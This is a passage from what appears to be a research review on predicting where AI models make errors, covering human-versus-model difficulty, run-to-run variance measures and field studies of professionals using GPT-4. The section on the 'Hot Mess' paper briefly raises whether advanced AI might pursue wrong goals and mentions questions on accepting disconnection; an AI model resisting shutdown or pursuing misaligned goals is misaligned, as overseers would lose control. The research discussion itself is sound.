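Outside mathematics, some studies find much closer agreement between people and models. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 very short stories to 120 people and eight models, seven of them reasoning models. They chose which of two explanations better connected the beginning of a story to its end. After controlling for problem length, the share of models that got an item right correlated at about 0.67 with the share of people who did. People were right 82.5% of the time on the items that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, and 47.8% on those it got wrong.

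Arthur also ran GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. At low effort it made 28 errors, 24 of them on the one-third of items that people found hardest. At high effort it made 22 errors, 16 of them on those same items. The extra reasoning reduced the errors on hard items, but a reviewer who started with those items would still have found nearly three-quarters of the remaining errors.

The study probably overstates the agreement a user would find, for two reasons. First, it averages over eight models, which smooths out the quirks of each, while a user normally relies on one. For the three single models that Arthur reports, the correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.60 at the same decoding setting. Second, people did slightly worse than a coin toss on the items that DeepSeek-R1 missed, so some of those items may have misleading or wrong answer keys. With a wrong key, people and models are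 marked wrong on the same item, which raises the correlation.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday causal reasoning and found that the two groups made similar errors. For one model, gemma-4-12b, accuracy across categories of question had a 0.89 correlation with human accuracy. But category averages hide differences between individual questions, so the correlation is more useful for choosing which kinds of question to check than for choosing individual answers.

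Human difficulty also tracks errors in a more recent frontier model. Van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, wrote Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one word, and collected three human answers to each of 200 puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 88.8% of them, far more than the best human participant. On the 43 puzzles that no participant solved, it got 72.5% right. Its error rate on those puzzles was therefore 27.5%, about four times the roughly 7% implied for the rest.

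Agreement is weaker on abstract visual puzzles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used 400 tasks from ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. As reasoning effort went from low to medium to high, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 25% to 51% to 72%, but the correlation between its success rates on individual tasks and people's stayed weak, between 0.30 and 0.34. Qwen3.5-27B's correlation with people was in the same range. The models agreed better with each other, at 0.49 to 0.82, so random variation in their answers can't fully explain the low agreement with people.

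People and models made similar kinds of mistakes on these puzzles. Both tended to apply a rule that was simpler than the right one, or that fitted only some of the examples. In one task, many people picked the rightmost shape when the rule called for the least common one. Someone who knows this tendency knows what mistakes to look for in an answer, but not which tasks the model will fail.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for video models in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*. They trained a small classifier on each model's internal representations to predict whether two objects in a clip would touch. The best model, V-JEPA2, was right on 73.2% of 1,200 clips and people on 74.2%, but the correlation between a clip's difficulty for people and its difficulty for the model was only 0.38. On the clips that most people got wrong, the model was right 50.4% of the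 time, which is chance level. That is still 20 points better than people did, but their score was bound to be low because these clips were selected for human errors.

In this study, the kind of scene was another clue to where a model would err. V-JEPA2 was right on 84% of collision clips but only 58% of domino clips, and anyone can tell the two apart before running the model. The study has limited bearing on language models, because it kept the video models fixed and tested them on a single yes-or-no question.

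Human difficulty seems to be a better guide to model errors on everyday stories than on coloured grids or simulated physics. This may be because language models learn from text people wrote and so pick up some human habits of thought. These studies can't show whether this is the reason, since they used different models and different measures of agreement.

### Whether capability restores a safe region

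These studies offer some support for the strict version of the second premise. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed on some of the puzzles that people could solve, and reasoning added a few errors on exam questions that models had previously got right. Neither result shows a level of human difficulty below which greater capability eliminated errors.

If a user can tolerate more errors, the exam results count against the premise. With two errors in 339 questions, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 2%, provided the questions are a fair sample and nobody chose the model for its score. A user who can accept that rate could treat this whole type of exam question as a safe region for Gemini 3 Pro Preview at its highest setting, without using difficulty to find it, but the results are not enough for a user who needs an error rate of one in a thousand.

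Where capable models made enough errors to reveal a pattern, they generally did worse on the tasks that people found harder, though the link was often weak. The studies do not show that these models err independently of human difficulty.

Nearly all of this evidence, however, measures difficulty by how often people failed, which users rarely know, so they have to judge for themselves how hard a task is. The Korean examiners made such a judgment when they gave each question three or four points, and their points explain 15% of the variation in model accuracy without extended reasoning but only 5% with it. A two-value scale is bound to be crude, but the drop suggests that people's judgments of difficulty may stop being useful for predicting model errors well before their actual failure rates do.

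## Errors that change from run to run

A user who knows how hard a task is for people can at best estimate how likely a system is to fail at it. When results vary from run to run, even a perfect estimate would not let her predict which run will fail. Running the tasks again exposes some of the errors, and how many depends on how many would recur.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians split a predictor's error into *bias*, the error that remains after averaging over many predictions, and *variance*, the error that comes from individual predictions scattering around that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to repeated runs of one model on the same question. They call the variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*:

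error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

where each term is a sum over all the questions. At 0, every error is the same on every run. At 1, all the error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose a model writes code that has to pass a test, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. If the code passes in 90% of runs, the average score is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of the target of 1, so bias² is 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Together they equal the 10% error rate, and error-incoherence is 0.9. If the code passes in only 10% of runs, bias² is 0.81, the variance is again 0.09, and error-incoherence is 0.1.

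For one pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the success rate. For a set of equally weighted tests, it is the probability that a second run succeeds where the first one failed, which is what a reviewer considering a rerun needs to know. For multiple-choice questions, the paper mainly uses a formula that compares probabilities across the options, so those values don't have exactly this meaning.

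### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about the models' own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so a user who repeats the same prompt might see less variation than they did.

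When the researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length. Models were also less accurate on the questions that took longer, so the rise could simply mean that errors vary more on tasks that are hard for the model. To test this, the researchers split the runs on each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both halves. The researchers found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they counted actions instead of reasoning length.

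An unusually long run is therefore some evidence that another run might end differently, but only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Human difficulty ratings would be a poor substitute for monitoring run length, since models reasoned for about equally long on the three hardest of GPQA's human-rated difficulty levels.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were very noisy. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence also tended to rise with model size in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3 family. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In that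 artificial task, bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew.

The share of errors due to variance can rise even as their number falls. If variance accounts for 40 of a small model's 80 errors and 20 of a larger model's 30, its share rises from half to two-thirds, while the number of errors it causes halves.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the finding about long runs, which compared runs under the same budget, whereas a larger budget lets a model reason more on every run. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives models more chance to correct themselves, but they could not confirm this because the companies do not publish how their budgets work.

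*Ensembling*, which combines several answers to one question, had a clearer effect. Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from up to 32 runs of o4-mini on GPQA. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of runs, so averaging four runs left about a quarter of it, but bias did not change. Majority voting has a similar limit and can even make errors more frequent. If a model chooses the wrong one of two options in 60% of runs, the majority answer from five independent runs is wrong 68% of the time.

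### Criticism of the measure

The paper came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, and its main question was whether advanced AI systems will fail by pursuing the wrong goals or by behaving inconsistently. Most of the published criticism is about that question. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper and its publicity use "incoherence" sometimes in a narrow technical sense and sometimes in the ordinary one. The paper's conference abstract calls the measure "incoherence", but the current version calls it "error-incoherence", which makes the confusion less likely.

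One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it scores as extremely incoherent even though it rarely errs. The critic asked why this should reassure anyone that the model would not pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such a model would put people in a much better position. He also expects measured relationships between types of error to predict the behaviour of very advanced systems better than thought experiments do.

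For unintended mistakes, the critic's example mainly shows that error-incoherence means little without the error rate. A reviewer needs the error rate to know how many errors to expect, and error-incoherence to know how many of those errors a rerun might expose.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a problem that matters more here. It argues that the results do not establish the paper's conclusion, because they also fit a plausible hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models tested. A test can distort the measure if, for example, some of its answer keys are wrong. Hägele and colleagues assume there are no wrong keys, but Vendrow and colleagues found faulty questions in many older benchmarks. A good model will "fail" a question with a wrong key on every run, and the formula counts this as bias. As models improve on easy questions, faulty keys make up more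 of the remaining errors, which could explain part of the fall in error-incoherence on those questions. Faulty keys are less likely to explain the difference between long and short runs, because both halves contain the same questions.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that the measure groups together failures with different causes and fixes. This is a serious limitation for a developer trying to repair a model, but it matters less to a reviewer, who can catch an inconsistent answer without knowing its cause.

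### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured the same kind of variation in agents. They tested 15 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in spring 2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

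They ran every task five times and calculated *outcome consistency*. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task that it solves in 80% of runs scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. This equals 1 minus twice the probability that two runs have different outcomes, and that probability is 32% here. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

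An agent tends to look more consistent over five runs than it is. If it succeeds at a task 80% of the time, its expected consistency score from five runs is about 0.49, although its true score is 0.36. A user who learns from experience can be misled in the same way, because there is a 33% chance that all five runs will succeed.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in different orders. Some were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed every time.

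These differences appeared even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models had no such setting, so the researchers ran them with their defaults. Even at zero, small rounding differences and changes in server load can alter the output.

The paper also gives each agent an overall reliability score, which averages its consistency, its robustness to changes such as reworded instructions, and the accuracy of its confidence. This score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration (how closely confidence matches the actual success rate) improved more than discrimination (how well confidence separates successes from failures), which got worse on GAIA in some of the newest models. Reasoning models were generally more reliable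 than others, but not clearly more consistent on τ-bench, and their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the τ-bench result is based on 26 tasks, so each task makes up almost 4% of it. Each benchmark used only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another could give different results. The choice of measures and their equal weighting are matters of judgment. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in uses that need a higher setting. Readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so consistency figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

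### What a second run can expose

An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than an inconsistent one once someone has identified those tasks. Until then, the consistent agent's errors are harder to catch, because running it again doesn't reveal them.

Suppose three systems each get 20% of their tasks wrong. The first has a 20% chance of failing each time it runs any task. The second always fails on 10% of its tasks and fails at random on the rest often enough to bring its error rate to 20%. The third always fails on the same 20% of tasks. A reviewer runs each system twice on 1,000 tasks and can tell when the two outcomes differ.

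| | All errors random | Half the errors on tasks that always fail | Same tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the two runs differ | 320 | 178 | 0 |
| Tasks on which both runs fail | 40 | 111 | 200 |
| First-run errors that the second run exposes | 160 of 200 | 89 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Error rate where the outcomes match | 5.9% | 13.5% | 20% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
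| Error-incoherence | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 |

With the first system, a careful reviewer who checks only the 320 tasks on which the runs differ finds 160 of the 200 errors. She would find 64 on average by checking 320 tasks at random. With the third system, the second run doesn't help her choose which tasks to check. Yet the third system has a perfect consistency score, so high consistency does not mean that an answer is safe to accept when the runs agree.

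Repeated runs help detect only the errors that vary between runs. If the first system ran each of 1,000 tasks three times, it would fail all three times on only 8 of them, but the reviewer would have to check 480 tasks with mixed outcomes. The second system fails on 100 tasks every time, so those errors would remain undetected however many times it ran.

These figures assume that two failed runs give the same wrong answer. That is always true on a yes-or-no question, but on other questions the wrong answers may differ, and comparing them then exposes the error. For example, GPT-OSS-120B answered the exam question with 4√13 or 16 instead of 4. A reviewer who saw both answers would know that something was wrong, but a majority vote among the five attempts would have picked a wrong answer.

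Comparing runs also works less well when a task has many good answers. Two correct programs or reports can look very different, so a person or an automatic test has to decide whether the differences matter. Comparison is also difficult when actions cannot be undone, because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, people usually cannot reset the world and let an agent try again. A company could run an agent twice on a copy of its booking system before letting it change any real bookings, but once the agent has issued a real refund, a second run comes too late to prevent it.

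A reviewer can find out which of the three systems hers resembles by rerunning the tasks behind a representative sample of outputs she knows to be wrong. If 40 out of 50 come out right the second time, most of the system's errors vary, and disagreement between runs is a good guide to what needs checking. If only 5 do, she should give little weight to agreement between two runs.

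## How people form expectations about where AI will fail

Few users rerun a sample of known failures to learn how their AI system errs. Instead, they see it succeed or fail a few times and guess from that where it will fail, much as they would with a new colleague. According to the third premise, people who guess this way expect errors in the wrong places.

### Generalising from a single answer

After seeing a model's answer to one question, a person forms a belief about whether the same model will get another question right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the *human generalization function*.

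Researchers asked online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Each participant then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from school subjects and law to reasoning puzzles. In a pilot that paired questions at random, participants usually kept their original estimate. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages and, after each one, trained a program to find pairs more likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 examples.

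They then tested how well various programs could predict whether a person would revise an estimate. The best was BERT, a small language model from 2018, with an AUROC of 0.81. A baseline that used only whether the observed answer was right scored 0.60. The test was fairly easy because its pairs came from the two extremes of an earlier ranking by predicted change, but people's generalisations clearly follow some pattern. BERT predicted more revisions after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%).

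A more capable model can serve a user worse if she generalises wrongly from the answers she has seen. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After asking each model a few questions, the user gives the first only arithmetic and gets no errors. She decides that the second is good at all mathematics, gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, and gets errors on a third of them.

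Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, all from around 2023 and now several generations old. They used BERT to simulate people's beliefs and scored each belief *b* that an answer would be right as

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then divided the average by its highest possible value. A larger *α* puts more weight on wrong answers and represents a more cautious user, who delegates a question only if *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model.

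The paper's scores support a narrower claim than its conclusion that, when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, and the division removes the effect of how many there are. The scores therefore roughly measure how much the simulated users doubted the answers that each model got wrong. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, they gave those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right.

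The simulated users were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's errors than Alpaca's, which supports the third premise. But a cautious user would not necessarily have been safer with Alpaca, because a weaker model can give users more wrong answers even when they foresee the same share of its errors. For example, if a weak model errs on 600 of 1,000 questions and a strong one on 150, a user who delegates 60% of the questions each gets wrong receives 360 errors from the weak model and 90 from the strong one.

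### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people's expectations about AI failures come from how they judge each other. In their model, people assume that whoever attempts a task has a single level of ability, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They therefore treat failure on an easy task as stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

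For example, suppose strong students answer 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, weak students answer 80% and 20% correctly, and a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be either. If the student fails an easy question, the chance that he is strong drops from 50% to 9%. If he fails a hard one, it drops only to 33%.

This reasoning is sound for students, but it can mislead people about an AI system if they use the wrong scale of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux call the mistake *human projection*. They write the difficulty that a person thinks a task has for AI as

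*λ* × (difficulty for people) + (1 − *λ*) × (difficulty for AI),

where *λ* runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for full projection.

Researchers compared ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of August 2023) with adults recruited online on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. ChatGPT's failure rate was about a fifth whether people found the problems easy or hard, but participants expected it to do worse on the problems people found harder. For each extra percentage point of people who got a problem wrong, participants predicting ChatGPT's performance lowered their estimate of its success by 0.32 points, while those predicting another person's performance lowered theirs by 0.65. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained more after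 it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

The slope for ChatGPT was 0.32, half the slope for people, so participants did not treat it entirely as a person. Whether the remaining slope is a mistake depends on the model. In Park and colleagues' exam results, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning also had a slope of 0.32, though GPT-5.1's was lower. The exact match is a coincidence, since the tests and test-takers differ. But expectations that were wrong about ChatGPT in 2023 may be roughly right about some later models.

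People also project onto AI their sense of what counts as a reasonable misunderstanding. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing. The answers were about equally useless, but some were further from the question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a person would be more likely to mistakenly give advice on where to install one than advice on baby food.

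Parents who saw the stranger failures lost more trust in the chatbot, Dewey. When offered a link to Dewey or one to parenting articles, 39% of them chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other parents. Of those who saw the stranger failures, 1.3% went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others, but each group had about 450 parents, so these figures represent roughly 6 and 15 people. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strange failures were weak evidence against Dewey, because raters found a large majority of its answers highly useful.

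### A failed prediction about easy errors

If people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks humans do, errors on easy tasks should put them off an AI tool more than errors on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this preregistered prediction on 577 US adults. Participants saw an AI tool make ten diagrams from text instructions. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool to make new diagrams from their own instructions, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

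More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But participants bid an average of 23 cents after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 after seeing errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant. A prediction that several errors would widen this gap also failed.

The researchers also predicted that one easy error would deter people at least as much as three hard ones, and three easy errors at least as much as five hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents in people's bids. The second prediction held, but the first narrowly missed significance. Even the second result means little, because two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, which is less than the margin.

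These results are evidence against a large effect of projection on reliance, but a small one is still possible. The estimated difference between easy and hard errors was about 1 cent, with a standard error of about 1 cent, so the true difference could be around 3 cents, as large as the effect of two additional errors. However, easy errors lowered participants' survey ratings of how useful they expected AI to be significantly more than hard errors did.

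Average bids also cannot show whether people knew where the tool would fail. A participant who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones without changing her average.

### Which error patterns people can learn

Practice can improve people's expectations if the errors follow a simple rule. Bansal and colleagues had workers sort objects with advice from an AI system called Marvin. They define a system's *error boundary* as the division between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. They call a boundary parsimonious if a short rule describes it, such as "small circles", and stochastic if the rule changes only the probability of an error.

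Even a short rule took time to learn. For one worker, Marvin erred on every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in about the first 45 rounds. Workers earned less when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and they generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Each condition had 25 workers. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, so the results probably overstate how well people learn.

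Reasoning models made more errors on the hard questions of the Korean exam but also made some on easy ones, so their errors look more like the pattern that Marvin's workers failed to learn. A user would need many examples to notice such a difference in error rates.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested learning on their mathematics problems. Participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI system, half on problems that people find easy and half on problems they find hard. The person solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. After each choice, participants learned whether their pick had solved the problem. At the end, they chose whether the person or the AI would attempt ten more problems of each type.

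The best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems. Projection leads people away from this choice, because someone who sees the AI beat people on hard problems will infer that it is more capable and expect it to win on easy ones too. When the researchers gave the AI a name and a humanlike manner, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% gave it all the problems. When they presented it as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% gave it all the problems.

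Most participants therefore learned where the AI was worse, and some of the others may have been unlucky. If a participant tries the person and the AI 15 times each on easy problems and picks the one with the better record, she will wrongly pick the AI nearly a quarter of the time, because 15 attempts are too few to reliably distinguish the AI's 66% success rate from the person's 78%. Participants who made this mistake also lost only 1.2 successes out of 20 on average. But luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the two presentations, since the odds were the same in both.

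*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly et al., 2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared the effects of different error patterns.

### When an update moves the errors

An update to an AI system can make a user's knowledge of where it errs out of date. For example, a doctor might have found that she can trust a system's predictions of hospital readmission for elderly patients. The developer then replaces that system, which is 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The new system makes fewer mistakes overall, but the doctor is more likely to accept them because she still trusts its predictions for those patients.

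*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how updating an AI affects the people working with it. Workers played 150 rounds of a game with an AI called Marvin, whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. When the update only removed errors, workers' scores improved. When it also introduced new errors, they scored lower than with no update at all, because they had to relearn where Marvin made mistakes.

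Under the experiment's payoffs, an update can cost a worker most of her earnings. Before the update, a worker who knows the rule earns 4 cents on 80% of the objects, an average of 3.2 cents per round. Suppose all the new errors, 15% of objects, fall among those she used to accept, and she keeps playing by the old rule. She now earns 4 cents on the 65% of objects where she accepts right advice and loses 16 cents on the 15% where she accepts wrong advice, so her average falls to 0.2 cents. In the experiment, performance stabilised again after the disruption, but workers were still getting feedback after every round.

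The paper measures the *compatibility* of an update as the share of the old system's right answers that the new one also gets right. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The retrained classifiers ranked cases more accurately, but their compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Successive language models may differ less, since this was an unusually large change in training data. The researchers could raise compatibility by adding a training penalty for errors on examples that the old classifier got right. The first gains in compatibility reduced performance only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it more.

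### Rare errors and missing feedback

People have learned from experience to predict where an AI will err, but mainly in games with frequent errors and immediate feedback. In one such game, a worker who played 75 rounds with an AI called Marvin, which was 80% accurate, encountered about 15 errors. Someone whose system errs on 1% of tasks would have to use it 1,500 times to encounter as many, which takes 75 working days at 20 tasks a day. If she notices only one error in five, she would need 375 working days to notice 15, well over a year, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

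A user can also learn the wrong pattern when feedback is missing. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in drafting letters and 50 in answering tax questions, over equal numbers of tasks. A user who notices 90% of the errors in letters and 10% of the errors in tax answers will see 45 errors in letters and 5 in tax answers. She will conclude that the system is nine times as reliable on tax, and more experience of the same kind will make her more confident.

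She also gets no feedback on tasks she has stopped delegating. If an early failure persuades her to write all her letters herself, she won't find out when a later version can write them reliably. She could correct both mistakes by occasionally giving the system tasks she does not trust it with and having someone who knows the right answers check a random sample of its work. She would have to repeat this after each update.

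## Field experiments on where professionals expect AI to help

Most of the evidence on how people learn where AI fails comes from online participants who sorted simulated objects or predicted the scores of an unfamiliar chatbot. Professionals know their own work well and may use the same tool for months, so they might be better at foreseeing its failures. Researchers have run several experiments on professional work, but few asked people to predict which tasks would go wrong.

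### Overuse, underuse and misreading

A professional *overuses* an AI tool if she gives it work she would have done better or faster herself. She *underuses* it if she does work by hand that the tool would have improved. She *misreads* it if she is wrong afterward about how much it helped or harmed. For example, a translator overuses a tool if repairing its draft of a poem takes her longer than translating the poem herself would have. If she later believes the draft saved her time, she also misreads the tool.

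Researchers need different kinds of evidence to detect these mistakes. To detect overuse, they can give the tool to a random half of a group and leave them free to ignore it. If the people with access do worse, some of them probably used it where they shouldn't have. The same experiment can miss underuse, because someone who wrongly ignores the tool performs like people who never had it. To detect misreading, researchers also have to ask people what effect the tool had and compare their answers with the measured effect.

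All three mistakes are about the tool's effect on the work, not the errors in its output. A programmer might foresee exactly which code an AI system will get wrong and still underestimate how long that code will take to fix.

### Consultants with GPT-4

The best-known evidence of overuse comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports the results for 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of those in non-managerial consulting roles. Each consultant first did a task without AI to establish a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. They used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

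About half of the consultants (385) developed a shoe for a neglected market. This involved 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, based on a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
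| Shoe tasks: average quality on a 10-point scale | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand task: correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 made consultants faster on both kinds of work. It improved their answers on the shoe tasks but made them more likely to recommend the wrong brand. The share of consultants who recommended the right brand fell from 84.5% without AI to about 65% with it. This is a drop of 19 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms, although the paper's abstract describes consultants with AI as 19% less likely to be correct.

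If all the consultants with GPT-4 had foreseen that it would mislead them on the brand task, they could have ignored it and been right about as often as those without it. Instead, at least 19 in every 100 of them gave a wrong answer when they would have been right without it. The coherence scores suggest that a colleague reading the recommendations would have had little warning of the errors, since the group with the most wrong answers had the highest average score. However, these averages include both right and wrong recommendations, so they don't show that the wrong ones were as coherent as the right ones.

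### What the choice of tasks limits

The researchers chose the brand task because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong. They wanted a task that consultants would excel at but AI could not solve if someone simply pasted in the instructions. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers tested and revised both sets of tasks until the shoe tasks suited GPT-4 and the brand task did not.

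The experiment therefore shows how much harm GPT-4 can do on a task it gets wrong, but not how often such tasks come up. Access to GPT-4 would add about 2 wrong recommendations per 1,000 tasks if 1% of a consultant's tasks were like the brand task, and about 39 if 20% were.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether consultants can tell which tasks suit AI. Each consultant worked on only one of the two sets of tasks, so the researchers could not compare how the same person treated both. A consultant given both might have relied on GPT-4 for the press release and worked through the interviews herself.

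The paper's central idea is the "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that seem equally difficult to people can fall on either side of the limit of what AI does well. A well-known diagram draws this frontier as an uneven line, but the paper describes it as stylised, with no real tasks or measurements behind it. The experiment tested one set of tasks well inside the frontier and one task outside it. The results show that AI can help with one realistic assignment and worsen performance on another, but not how uneven the frontier is.

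The pretests also show that people can discover some failures in advance. The researchers knew that GPT-4 would mislead consultants on the brand task because they had tried the task with it several times. The consultants had to judge the task without that experience.

### Training and underuse

The overview slightly improved quality on the shoe tasks. On the brand task, consultants who received it did worse than those who had only GPT-4 (60% against 70.6%), even though, according to BCG, it also covered the technology's limitations. The firm suggests that training may have made them overconfident. But chance could also explain the difference. With about 120 consultants in each group, a gap at least that large would arise about 8% of the time if the overview had no effect. There is much stronger evidence that the overview failed to remove the harm from using GPT-4, since consultants without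 AI achieved 84.5%.

BCG also claims to have found underuse. Its *How People Create and Destroy Value with Generative AI* (2023) concludes that people mistrust AI where it can contribute a lot of value and trust it too much where it is not competent. On the creative product work, about 90% of participants improved when they used GPT-4. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank, participants did best when they did not try to improve GPT-4's output.

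That is weak evidence of underuse. The researchers randomly assigned access to GPT-4, but consultants chose how much to edit. Those who edited heavily may have started with poorer drafts, in which case editing could have helped them and still left them behind. The result was also likely because the researchers had selected tasks on which GPT-4 gave high-quality answers to simple prompts. Consultants who edited less might not do better on tasks chosen without regard to GPT-4's performance.

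### When the same tool helps some people and harms others

Colleagues' experience with AI can mislead a professional about where it will help her if the effect depends on the user. At BCG, consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task gained the most from GPT-4 on the shoe tasks, although the top half gained too. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* contrasts this with an experiment by Otis and colleagues on small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya. There, high performers benefited from AI-generated advice, while low performers tended to do worse when they followed it. A struggling entrepreneur who asked a successful one about the advice might hear that it works well, even though following it would probably hurt her own results.

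AI can also change which tasks are left for people. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment by Jia and colleagues with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers. A chatbot generated the sales leads, and human agents tried to persuade those customers to buy. Skilled agents benefited more than others. Less skilled agents took longer because the chatbot had filtered out uninterested customers, which left the agents with harder cases.

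This can lead an agent to misjudge the tool. Suppose she spends 5 minutes on an easy call and 15 on a hard one, and half her calls are easy, so her average is 10 minutes. If a chatbot takes over all the easy calls, her average rises to 15, although she handles hard calls as quickly as before. If she looked only at her average, she would think the chatbot had slowed her down.

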